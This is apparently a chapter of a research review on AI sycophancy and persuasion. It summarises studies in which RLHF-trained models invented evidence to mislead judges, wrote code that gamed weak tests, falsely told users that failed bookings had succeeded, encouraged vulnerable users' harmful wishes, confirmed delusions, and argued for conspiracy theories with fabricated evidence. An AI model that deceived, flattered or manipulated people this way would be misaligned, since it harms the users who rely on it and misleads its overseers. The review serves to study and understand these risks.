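Wen and colleagues tested this in 2024 on two tasks. In one, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. The researchers trained models with RLHF, then had people judge outputs from before and after the training without telling them which was which. For the story questions, the judges were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question and could consult the story. For the programs, they were 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The researchers paid both groups more for correct judgements.

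For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. The programming reward depended only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers that people accepted, before → after |
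|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. After training, the reading model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence, including statistics. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the judges' own tests. In one example, the human judge accepted the trained model's program, which passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, and rejected the original model's, which passed 58.3%.

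In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later reported serious problems with the reading task. The training code had cut each story from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 482. In roughly 87% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the whole story, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes, training with the general reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

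Wen and colleagues defended their design in a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They had withheld the story from the reward model because real people cannot check a long article against every answer, and they said many companies also have to shorten texts.

The critique greatly weakens the reading result as evidence about ordinary RLHF, since a model that can't find the right answer can improve little except its rhetoric. Both sets of results still agree with the retirement example, in that training rewarded accuracy when the judge could check the answer and persuasiveness when it could not. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human judges or retrain the programming model, and they said they would be somewhat surprised if the flaws they found explained most of the programming effect.

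### Finding the susceptible 2%

Unlike the judges in that experiment, who were paid to be careful, ordinary users press thumbs-up for any reason they like. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when developers train on that kind of approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its responses. Over several rounds, they trained the model to produce more of what earned a thumbs-up and less of what earned a thumbs-down.

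In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a flight or something similar, but the booking tool always failed. Users could not see the error and disliked hearing about it. The model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In another setting, simulated users confided in the chatbot as they might in a therapist and described a harmful wish, such as going back to drugs. When all of them rewarded encouragement, the model learned to give it.

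Real people would not all do that, so the researchers made most of the users sensible. A susceptible user's background implied that the person was gullible or relied too heavily on the chatbot, while the other users' backgrounds implied that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else normal advice. The result held when the descriptions did not reveal that these users were gullible. Treating people differently according to what they will reward is also the strategy that earns the most in the retirement example.

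The experiment shows that a model in training can find and exploit an incentive to give harmful encouragement, even if that incentive exists in only one conversation in fifty. The researchers built the incentive into the simulation, so the experiment does not measure how many real users reward such encouragement.

Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of booking, for instance by mentioning bad weather in New York. Mixing in ordinary safety data, even as 75% of the total, did little to protect susceptible users in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests. The model that targeted 2% of users scored no worse than the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity, because it behaved well with nearly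 everyone.

Williams and colleagues also had the trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, though it was often openly willing to manipulate the user to that end. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, but if it does, a model can come to manipulate people without any stated wish to harm them.

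### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI soon had a similar problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about a day.

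OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May, in the fuller *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment. Because several changes were released together, nobody outside the company can say how much the ratings contributed.

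The update passed OpenAI's required pre-release checks, which did not include a test for sycophancy. Other tests of its behaviour looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version, though user approval is a poor test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

### How much of the blame belongs to ratings

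Sycophancy also has other causes. Yang and colleagues tested three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. On the 2022 opinion test, all three agreed with the user about 72% of the time before any training on example conversations or ratings. After training on example conversations, they agreed between 80% and 92% of the time.

On three tests of sycophancy, the models scored at least 92% as high before preference training as they did later. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. One model's score on the opinion test rose most in a later stage of training, which rewards answers a computer can verify.

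Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may have had an indirect effect, because larger commercial models that had been through preference training wrote many of the example conversations. The three models in the study were also far smaller than the leading chatbots, so the results might not apply to those chatbots.

Agreeing with someone is often correct. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore judged whether each user's claim deserved agreement. In the collection of ratings that the 2023 study had used, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in a collection designed to capture diverse values. Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right.

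When users of Chatbot Arena made a moral or personal claim that was wrong, the gap in favour of agreeable answers was 23.4 points, but it was slightly negative in the collection built for diverse values. How much people like flattery therefore seems to depend a good deal on who is rating and what the developer asks them to judge.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found two other sources of inappropriate agreement. Developers increasingly use AI judges in place of human raters, and a judge told to reward qualities such as empathy can also reward agreement. The researchers tested this on one small model, using qualities chosen because they seemed likely to cause the problem. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than with instructions that played those qualities down. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised it by about 7 points without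 further training.

Newer models are not clearly less sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared chatbot models, including those behind the leading consumer products of September 2026. Every model gave more considerations supporting the user than opposing them, with no significant trend after 2024. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found that sycophancy rose modestly in generation 2.5 and returned to about its 2.0 level in generation 3.0.

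### What Claude did in 1.5 million conversations

Researchers choose test questions to provoke bad behaviour, so tests can't show how often it occurs in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, language models read and classified the conversations.

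The study mainly measured the potential for harm. A conversation had severe "reality distortion potential" if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information. This happened in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. In 0.048% of conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they showed signs of having acted against their own values, such as by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The researchers regard these two figures as lower bounds, since most people would not come back to tell Claude what had happened.

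The risk varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

Claude most often distorted reality through sycophantic validation, and it rarely invented things outright. Some users described ordinary events, such as a technical glitch, as proof that people were spying on them. Claude replied with phrases like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and the users built further on each confirmation. Most were actively looking for agreement, so Claude was usually strengthening a belief they already held.

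The researchers then examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief. The share fell well below average only where there were signs, often including regret, that users had acted or judged something against their own values. People do not dislike a false belief while they hold it, so their approval is an especially poor defence against this kind of harm.

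These ratings apply to whole conversations, come only from people who chose to give one, and don't show how the same person would have rated a more honest reply. They also do not prove that training on them made Claude sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues took 360 prompts designed to invite distorting replies, had a Claude model write 32 answers to each, and let a standard Anthropic preference model choose among them. Giving the preference model more answers to choose from barely changed the share of distorting replies, whereas in the retirement plan example, the invented reward model made the problem worse.

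The rates are approximate. The classifier's rating was within one level of the human label more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard of agreement on a four-level scale.

### Logic on average, validation at the edges

A second study of unprompted behaviour gives a more favourable picture. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, April 2026) reports an audit of five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers took 40 questions from Reddit on marketing, politics, mental health and general explanations, and simulated 6,000 conversations with users who replied in various styles. In one condition, the models were not instructed to persuade. The researchers compared the models' persuasive techniques with those in popular Reddit comments on the same posts.

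The models appealed to logic in 68.9% of their replies, while people did so in 22.6%. People used more negative emotion and more personal testimony from non-experts, and they sometimes made threats, which the models never did. When the researchers told the models to be persuasive, the models used even more logic and almost stopped inviting the user to reflect.

At least one technique appeared in 99.96% of the models' replies, compared with 63.4% of people's. The list of techniques includes encouragement and giving evidence, so nearly any helpful answer contains one. The high figure therefore does not mean that chatbots are constantly trying to change people's minds.

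The two studies are compatible, partly because severe distortion is rare. At the rate Sharma and colleagues found, 6,000 conversations would contain only about five severe cases, which would barely affect an average. The subject of the conversation also matters. In the mental-health conversations, encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies, compared with 19.6% overall, and affirmation and compliments were also more common. Distressed people often need such support, but it does harm if it supports a false belief.

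Poungpeth and colleagues also counted arguments by their form without checking whether they were sound, so they would have counted the invented statistics in the 2024 reading experiment as evidence. In the Claude conversations, the second most common way of distorting reality was false precision, meaning exact claims about things nobody could know, such as what another person secretly felt. Someone counting techniques could therefore classify a reply as rational persuasion even though it confirms a delusion.

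In the severe conversations with Claude, real people kept returning for another confirmation, often over dozens of exchanges and sometimes over more than 200. Simulated users probably didn't reproduce this either, because they were following an assigned style of reply, with no belief to protect and nothing to gain from hearing that they were right.

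## What persuaded people in the large political trials of 2024 to 2026

In most of the conversations described so far, nobody had asked the chatbot to change the user's mind. Researchers have also run trials in which they instruct a model to persuade people of a political position. These trials show what models can achieve when told to persuade, but not what chatbots do unprompted. Some are large enough to compare different ways of arguing.

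The early trials mostly compared AI with ordinary people. Anthropic published measurements of its models' persuasiveness in 2024, and in 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported on debates between people and GPT-4, some of which had the model tailor its case to its opponent. The results of such studies conflicted. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven of them, with 17,422 participants, and found practically no difference on average between AI and human persuaders. The gap was 0.02 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average.

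However, chance explains only about a quarter of the variation between the results, so the average combines trials that really did differ. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old. In seven, people read a single message instead of having a conversation. Hölbling and colleagues found signs that conversation gave AI an advantage once they allowed for the model and the topic, but they warned that 12 comparisons were too few to separate so many factors. Rough parity was a fair summary of the evidence up to May 2025, when their search ended, but it is weak evidence of how newer models perform in live conversation.

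### Eight ways of arguing

A much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 adults in the UK and had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 political issues. Several of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. The trial used the before-and-after design described earlier, with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges without losing pay, but they stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes.

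The average version of the AI moved people by 9.4 percentage points. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points more. Between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

In each conversation, the researchers randomly gave the model one of eight strategies. The 2025 preprint of the same study defines them:

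| Strategy | Instruction to the model |
|---|---|
| Information | Present many facts and pieces of evidence |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a compelling narrative |
| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the listener's own moral values |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the listener's views before arguing |
| Norms | Show that other people, especially similar ones, agree |
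| Debate | Combine rhetorical techniques found in UK parliamentary debates |
| Mega | Choose freely among the strategies above |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible |

The instruction to use information worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction to be persuasive. The next-best instruction beat the basic one by about 1.4 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction.

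This does not prove that facts beat stories in general. The storytelling strategy called for personal experiences, which a language model does not have. People may also find a machine's interest in their moral values less convincing than a canvasser's. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise limit their conclusion to these strategies as language models carried them out. None of the eight instructions told a model to frighten, shame or rush anybody, so the study did not compare information with those tactics. Trials in 2026 tested such tactics separately.

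### What made models more persuasive

Much of the older argument about AI persuasion assumed that persuasive power would rise with general ability. Size did help, but other changes often mattered more:

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 in place of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A reward model choosing each reply, in open models | 2.3 |
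| A reward model choosing each reply, in leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| Training open models to imitate successful conversations | 0.3, within chance |
| The information strategy in place of the basic one | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size and differed in the later training OpenAI gave them. OpenAI has not said it was trying to make the model more persuasive, so a large gain in persuasiveness may have been a side effect.

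The reward model was like those developers use to predict user approval, but it predicted how far each reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, the AI wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model chose one. Adding the reward model raised a small Llama model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Restricting the largest commercial models would therefore not stop others from building a fairly persuasive system.

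The small gain from personal information surprised many people, given the fear of "microtargeting" since the 2016 campaigns in Britain and the United States. The researchers tried several methods, including training on each person's age, politics, party and stated reasons, and none added more than one point. But models without this information could still read whatever the person had just typed. The comparison therefore shows that background information adds little when people are already explaining what they think, not that answering their particular objections is useless.

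In a second study published that month in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues randomly assigned participants to talk to an AI that supported one of the leading candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reports that these conversations changed preferences more than traditional video adverts do, and that participants again seemed to be persuaded by relevant facts and evidence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, puts the effect at several times that of a typical political advert. Both writers doubt that AI persuasion has much influence outside experiments, but neither disputes this result.

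### More claims, and more false ones

To find out why the information strategy worked, the *Science* trial measured each conversation's information density, meaning the number of checkable claims it contained. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims from the transcripts, and a version of it with web search scored their accuracy. Two professional fact-checkers examined a sample, and their counts and scores correlated closely with the model's.

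Strategies that produced more claims also moved people further, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. Information density explained 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all conditions, and 75% among models with developers' own training. It was the best single explanation in the data, but far from a complete one. For example, the reward model added only about one claim per conversation to the open models, which at 0.3 points a claim accounts for roughly a seventh of the 2.3 points gained.

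The researchers also randomised the strategies rather than the number of claims. Telling the model to use facts may have changed the quality of its reasoning or its tone as well.

81% of the claims were accurate, meaning they scored above 50 out of 100, which is a fairly lenient standard. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, it went from fewer than ten claims per conversation to more than 25, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell by 10 and 14 points in two experiments. The newer GPT-4o was also about 12.5 points less accurate than the version it replaced.

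Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated the effect of combining the most effective model, strategy, training and personal information. Such a system would move people by 15.9 points, and would move those who initially disagreed by 26.1 points. Its conversations would contain 22.5 claims, about seven of them inaccurate (30%), while the average conversation contained 5.6 claims, about one of them inaccurate (16%).

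The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one large Llama model to fabricate information, its accuracy fell slightly and it became no more persuasive. Conversations containing more false claims were also no more persuasive once the analysis controlled for the total number of claims. The inaccuracy may arise because a model that has to supply a great many facts runs out of accurate ones.

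Reassuringly, this means a campaign would gain little by ordering its chatbot to lie. The worry is that a campaign asking only for persuasion and plenty of evidence would spread many more falsehoods, even though nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. The loss of accuracy is not inevitable, since imitating successful conversations made the open models about five points more accurate. But it did not make them more persuasive, so a developer interested only in persuasion would have had no reason to use this method.

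### Debaters, canvassers and AI

If the number of claims matters this much, AI should have an advantage over any human, because it can write hundreds of words in a moment. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (first released in June 2026), using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The trial covered ten UK policy positions. Participants did not know whether their partner was human or AI, and the control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI persuaders, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, used the information strategy.

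To find their strongest human competitors, the researchers ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The researchers let the debaters choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of research, and offered them prizes of up to £1,000.

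| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters only with the AI in the same experiment, which led them by 6.0 points before coaching. No individual human did as well as the average AI. Among participants who had opposed a position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

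The models were more persuasive than people selected for their skill at argument. At least for text, this answers a question left open by the older debate, in which sceptics had suggested that evolution might have left AI little room to surpass people at persuasion. But the human persuaders were strangers to their listeners, could not paste in prepared answers, and could not begin typing until their partner had replied. A trusted friend, or an experienced politician speaking face to face, might do much better.

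The coaching lasted two four-hour sessions. Debaters could practise against the AI, see how much each of their conversations had changed the listener's view, and ask what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more claims. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could have been chance.

Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages made much more difference. It had been answering in under a second and averaging 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The researchers made some of the AI persuaders wait about 92 seconds and write about 55 words. Those persuaders' lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

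The slowed AI made about 12 claims per conversation, down from 37. Participants' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell sharply, nearly twice as far as their ratings of how well it had understood them or how enjoyable it was. These results fit the idea that AI wins by supplying more information.

The comparison between the coached debaters and the slowed AI fits less well. The debaters made 54% more claims after coaching, an increase of about 1.6, which implies roughly five claims per conversation. The slowed AI made more than twice as many but was no more persuasive. The debaters were therefore probably more persuasive per claim, perhaps because they chose their points better. AI's advantage in this trial seems to have come mostly from making more claims.

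### Donations, and what remained months later

In their final experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether people could be persuaded to give away money, not just to change their opinion on a survey. They gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve.

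Compared with the control group, people who talked to the canvassers gave 6.6 pence more, and people who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more. Claude persuaded somewhat more people to give, but the larger difference was in how much each donor gave. Participants were donating part of an unexpected bonus, so the result may not apply to monthly direct debits.

Afterwards, participants rated Claude higher than the canvassers on all 14 questions about how it had persuaded them. The questions covered feelings and anticipated regret as well as information. Because Claude scored higher on every question, the ratings cannot be used to identify which method worked. People who have just given money may also rate everything their partner said favourably.

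The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Among those who returned from the political experiments, typically ten months later, the effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a human from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 about four and a half months after the first, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on the amount donated.

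### Whether listeners can weigh what they hear

In these trials, the information strategy succeeded and fabricated evidence added nothing. Both results seem to support the view that AI persuades people rationally. Simon distinguishes persuasion from manipulation and treats the trials as evidence of persuasion by reasons. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026), which makes the lower-bound argument described earlier, holds that most real persuasion already works this way.

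But rational persuasion depends on people scrutinizing what they are told, and participants in these trials had little chance to do so. Six replies of 294 words come to about 1,760 words. At a typical 240 words a minute, they take more than seven minutes to read, or half of a 14-minute conversation. They contain about 37 checkable claims, and spending 30 seconds on each would take another 18 minutes.

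Listeners also did not sense which claims were false. In the expert trial, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether the listener thought the persuader had lied or made things up. People felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did.

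Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why making more claims persuades more people, but their data cannot distinguish between them. Each claim might add a little weight. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. Or people might take a long list as a sign that the case is strong.

The first two are compatible with fairly good reasoning, provided the claims are true. The third is a mental shortcut, and often a sensible one. When evidence takes effort to find, someone who can produce a lot of it has probably looked into the matter and probably has a decent case. But a language model can produce long lists of evidence with almost no effort, and in these trials it did so for whichever position the researchers had assigned. The length of the list is then very weak evidence of who is right, but listeners may still rely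 on it.

People may also argue less with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed everyday matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some were told they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people regard an AI's opinions as fixed, so they see little point in trying to change them. Arguing back is one of the main ways to test a claim, so a listener who gives it up loses some protection, even if the AI does nothing underhand.

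The slowed AI gave listeners fewer claims and more time to think, so its weaker effect does not show which of these matters more. There is weak evidence that people were not merely overwhelmed. Opinions that people form without much thought usually fade faster, yet AI's effect kept at least as large a share of its original size as the human persuaders' effect did. The evidence is weak because very little of either effect remained after ten months.

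The trials show that AI persuades by supplying information, but not that it persuades rationally. Some people surely changed their minds because they met a good argument they had not considered. Others probably gave in to more evidence than they could assess. The published averages do not show how many people were in each group, but the falling accuracy suggests that training a system harder for persuasion would put more people in the second group.

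### Persuading without knowing the listener's mind

Personal information has only a small effect on how persuasive recent models are. This suggests that they don't persuade the way a dangerous AI is also imagined to, by working out what each person believes and wants, then saying exactly the right thing. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, using o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025.

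The researchers built a game in which a persuader tries to get a listener to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust in it. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the listener doesn't know four of them. If the listener learns two specific facts, it will choose the persuader's proposal, but if it learns everything, it will choose a different one. To win, the persuader has to tell the truth selectively, like the assistant that mentioned only the month when the subscription would have saved money.

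In the first experiment, the listener was a program that always chose the best proposal according to its assigned values and the facts it had. It answered questions truthfully but offered no other information. When the persuaders could see the program's values and facts, o3 won 65% of the time and humans won 22%. When they had to find these out by asking, o3 won only 6% of the time, no better than guessing, and humans won 29%. Humans asked more questions than o3 and then revealed two or three facts, while o3 revealed about five.

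The result changed when human listeners played the same role with assigned values. Even when o3 had to discover what the listeners knew and wanted, it won 51% of the time, compared with 34% for human persuaders, though this gap could be due to chance. In a third experiment, listeners acted on their own views. o3 again did better than human persuaders, and the difference was clear when it could see information about the listener.

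When o3 had to ask questions, it almost never persuaded the program, a perfectly consistent listener, but it could persuade ordinary people. So something other than a careful plan based on the listener's mind persuaded them. It may have been rhetoric, or people may just be more cooperative than the program and say what they want without waiting for the right question. Moore and colleagues consider both possible, and add that o3's failure with the program might reflect a general weakness at planning over several steps. Newer models are much better at long tasks, so they may not fail in the same way.

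The experiment with people playing a role also had a serious weakness. The researchers excluded 182 of 413 games because, before anyone tried to persuade them, the listener had not picked the proposal that best fit their assigned values. Many listeners apparently found the task confusing, and confused people may be easier to lead. The researchers promised listeners $1 each time they finished with the best proposal, and listeners earned an average of nine cents in bonuses.

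This kind of persuader is less uncanny than the one writers on AI risk often imagined, but it is harder to guard against in one respect. Keeping personal data away from chatbots would prevent some abuses but remove little of the persuasive effect measured in these trials.

### The dispute over influence outside experiments

After the US midterms of November 2026, Tadepalli looked for the effects on elections that might be expected if AI can out-argue champion debaters, and concluded that persuasion in the laboratory had not translated into persuasion in the real world. A month earlier, Linch (2026) had reached a similar but more tentative view in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, adding that nobody knows much about how persuasive current systems are.

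Some of Tadepalli's evidence is weak. Tadepalli notes that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, about 90% of it from Republicans, who then did worse than the polls had predicted. But the large effects in the trials came from conversations, not adverts, and the Republicans might have done even worse without the adverts, since many things influence an election. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations, in which none of the five operations rose above the second level on a six-level scale of how far a campaign spreads. That report could cover only the operations OpenAI had caught, which may have been the clumsier ones.

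His best evidence comes from a campaign that used chatbots to canvass voters by text message. Only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied. If the chatbot had moved every one of them by 13 points, about as far as the AI moved people in the expert trial, the average change across all the targeted voters would have been only about 0.2 points. Most of that would probably have faded within a year.

Simon likewise considers persuasiveness the easy part and getting somebody's attention the hard part. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter would cost between $48 and $75 with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional methods. This would be a useful saving for a campaign, but not a dramatic one.

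The donation experiment and an earlier trial in 2026 both show that AI can change what people do as well as what they tell a survey. In the earlier trial, Hackenburg and other colleagues found that AI could persuade people to sign real petitions. However, information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to act, and changing people's attitudes did not reliably change their behaviour, which complicates the role of information in persuasion. Neither trial rules out Simon's objection, because the participants had agreed to take part in a study, so the AI already had their attention.

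A company whose chatbot people already use could slip political arguments into ordinary conversations. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 people who used a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

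Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force their users into a political argument.

This is the strongest evidence on the sceptics' side, since it tests influence in something close to ordinary use. But even a small effect could matter, because the developer of a popular chatbot could reach hundreds of millions of people at once, far more than a single campaign, and a change of 1 point could decide a close referendum. The chatbot in the experiment also waited for the subject to arise. One that steered users towards it would have had more opportunities to persuade them, though they would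 also have been more likely to notice.

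## Trials of false claims, hidden aims and manipulative tactics in 2026

Several experiments published in 2026 went further than the political trials, which did not test tactics such as fear, guilt and false urgency. They bear on the old claim that a system pursuing a goal would do better by abandoning honest argument. Whether that is true seems to depend on what the system is arguing for. Permission to lie made a large difference to a model defending false claims, but instructions to use manipulative tactics usually added little to what a model with a covert goal could already achieve.

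### Arguing for conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. They kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, so that the AI could move them either way. Each person then talked to a model randomly instructed to argue for or against the theory. In three of the four studies, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence.

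In the first study, a version of GPT-4o with almost all of its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points on average when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against one. The difference in size could be due to chance. A second study with the ordinary GPT-4o had nearly the same result. The ordinary model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the altered one, so its safeguards made no practical difference here. One participant rated the theory that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour at 49 beforehand and at 99 after GPT-4o had supplied fabricated evidence.

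An automated fact-check classed 91% of the participants' theories as false and 2% as true. If people could reliably tell good evidence from bad during a conversation, the model arguing against the theories should have been much more persuasive. On average it was not, though it produced more of the largest changes. In the first study it moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for the model arguing in favour. The model arguing in favour more often left people thinking that a theory might have some truth to it.

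People in the first two studies rated the model that promoted a theory as more informative, less adversarial and stronger in its arguments than the model that argued against it, and about equally unbiased. The participants already half believed the theories, so the model arguing against the theories had to contradict people, while the other could agree with them. However, when Costello and colleagues pooled all four studies, using only conversations in which the model had followed its instructions, the model arguing against the theories scored higher overall. The ratings are therefore weak evidence that people prefer an AI that misleads them.

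Correction worked well. The researchers told everyone who had heard the false case that the AI had probably misled them, then had a fresh model rebut its false claims one by one. In the first study this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The believer in aircraft trails went from 99 to 10. But the correction came within minutes, followed an admission from the researchers, and was made by a model that had read the whole conversation. Someone misled by a chatbot at home is unlikely to have any of these advantages.

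The fourth study also asked people to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. When the researchers told the AI to argue for the theory, that share rose by less than 9 points with three of the four models tested, and each rise could have been chance. With the fourth, GPT-5.2, the share fell by 20.8 points, because that model usually argued against the theory instead. People apparently want more certainty before repeating a claim in public than before giving it some credit privately, though nobody in the study posted anything.

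### What an instruction to be accurate changed

In the third study, the researchers withdrew permission to invent evidence and told the ordinary GPT-4o that it must always use accurate and truthful arguments. A second AI with web access scored the checkable claims that supported the model's side, and those scoring below 40 out of 100 count as false here.

| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
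|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o told to be accurate | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% | 4.0% |

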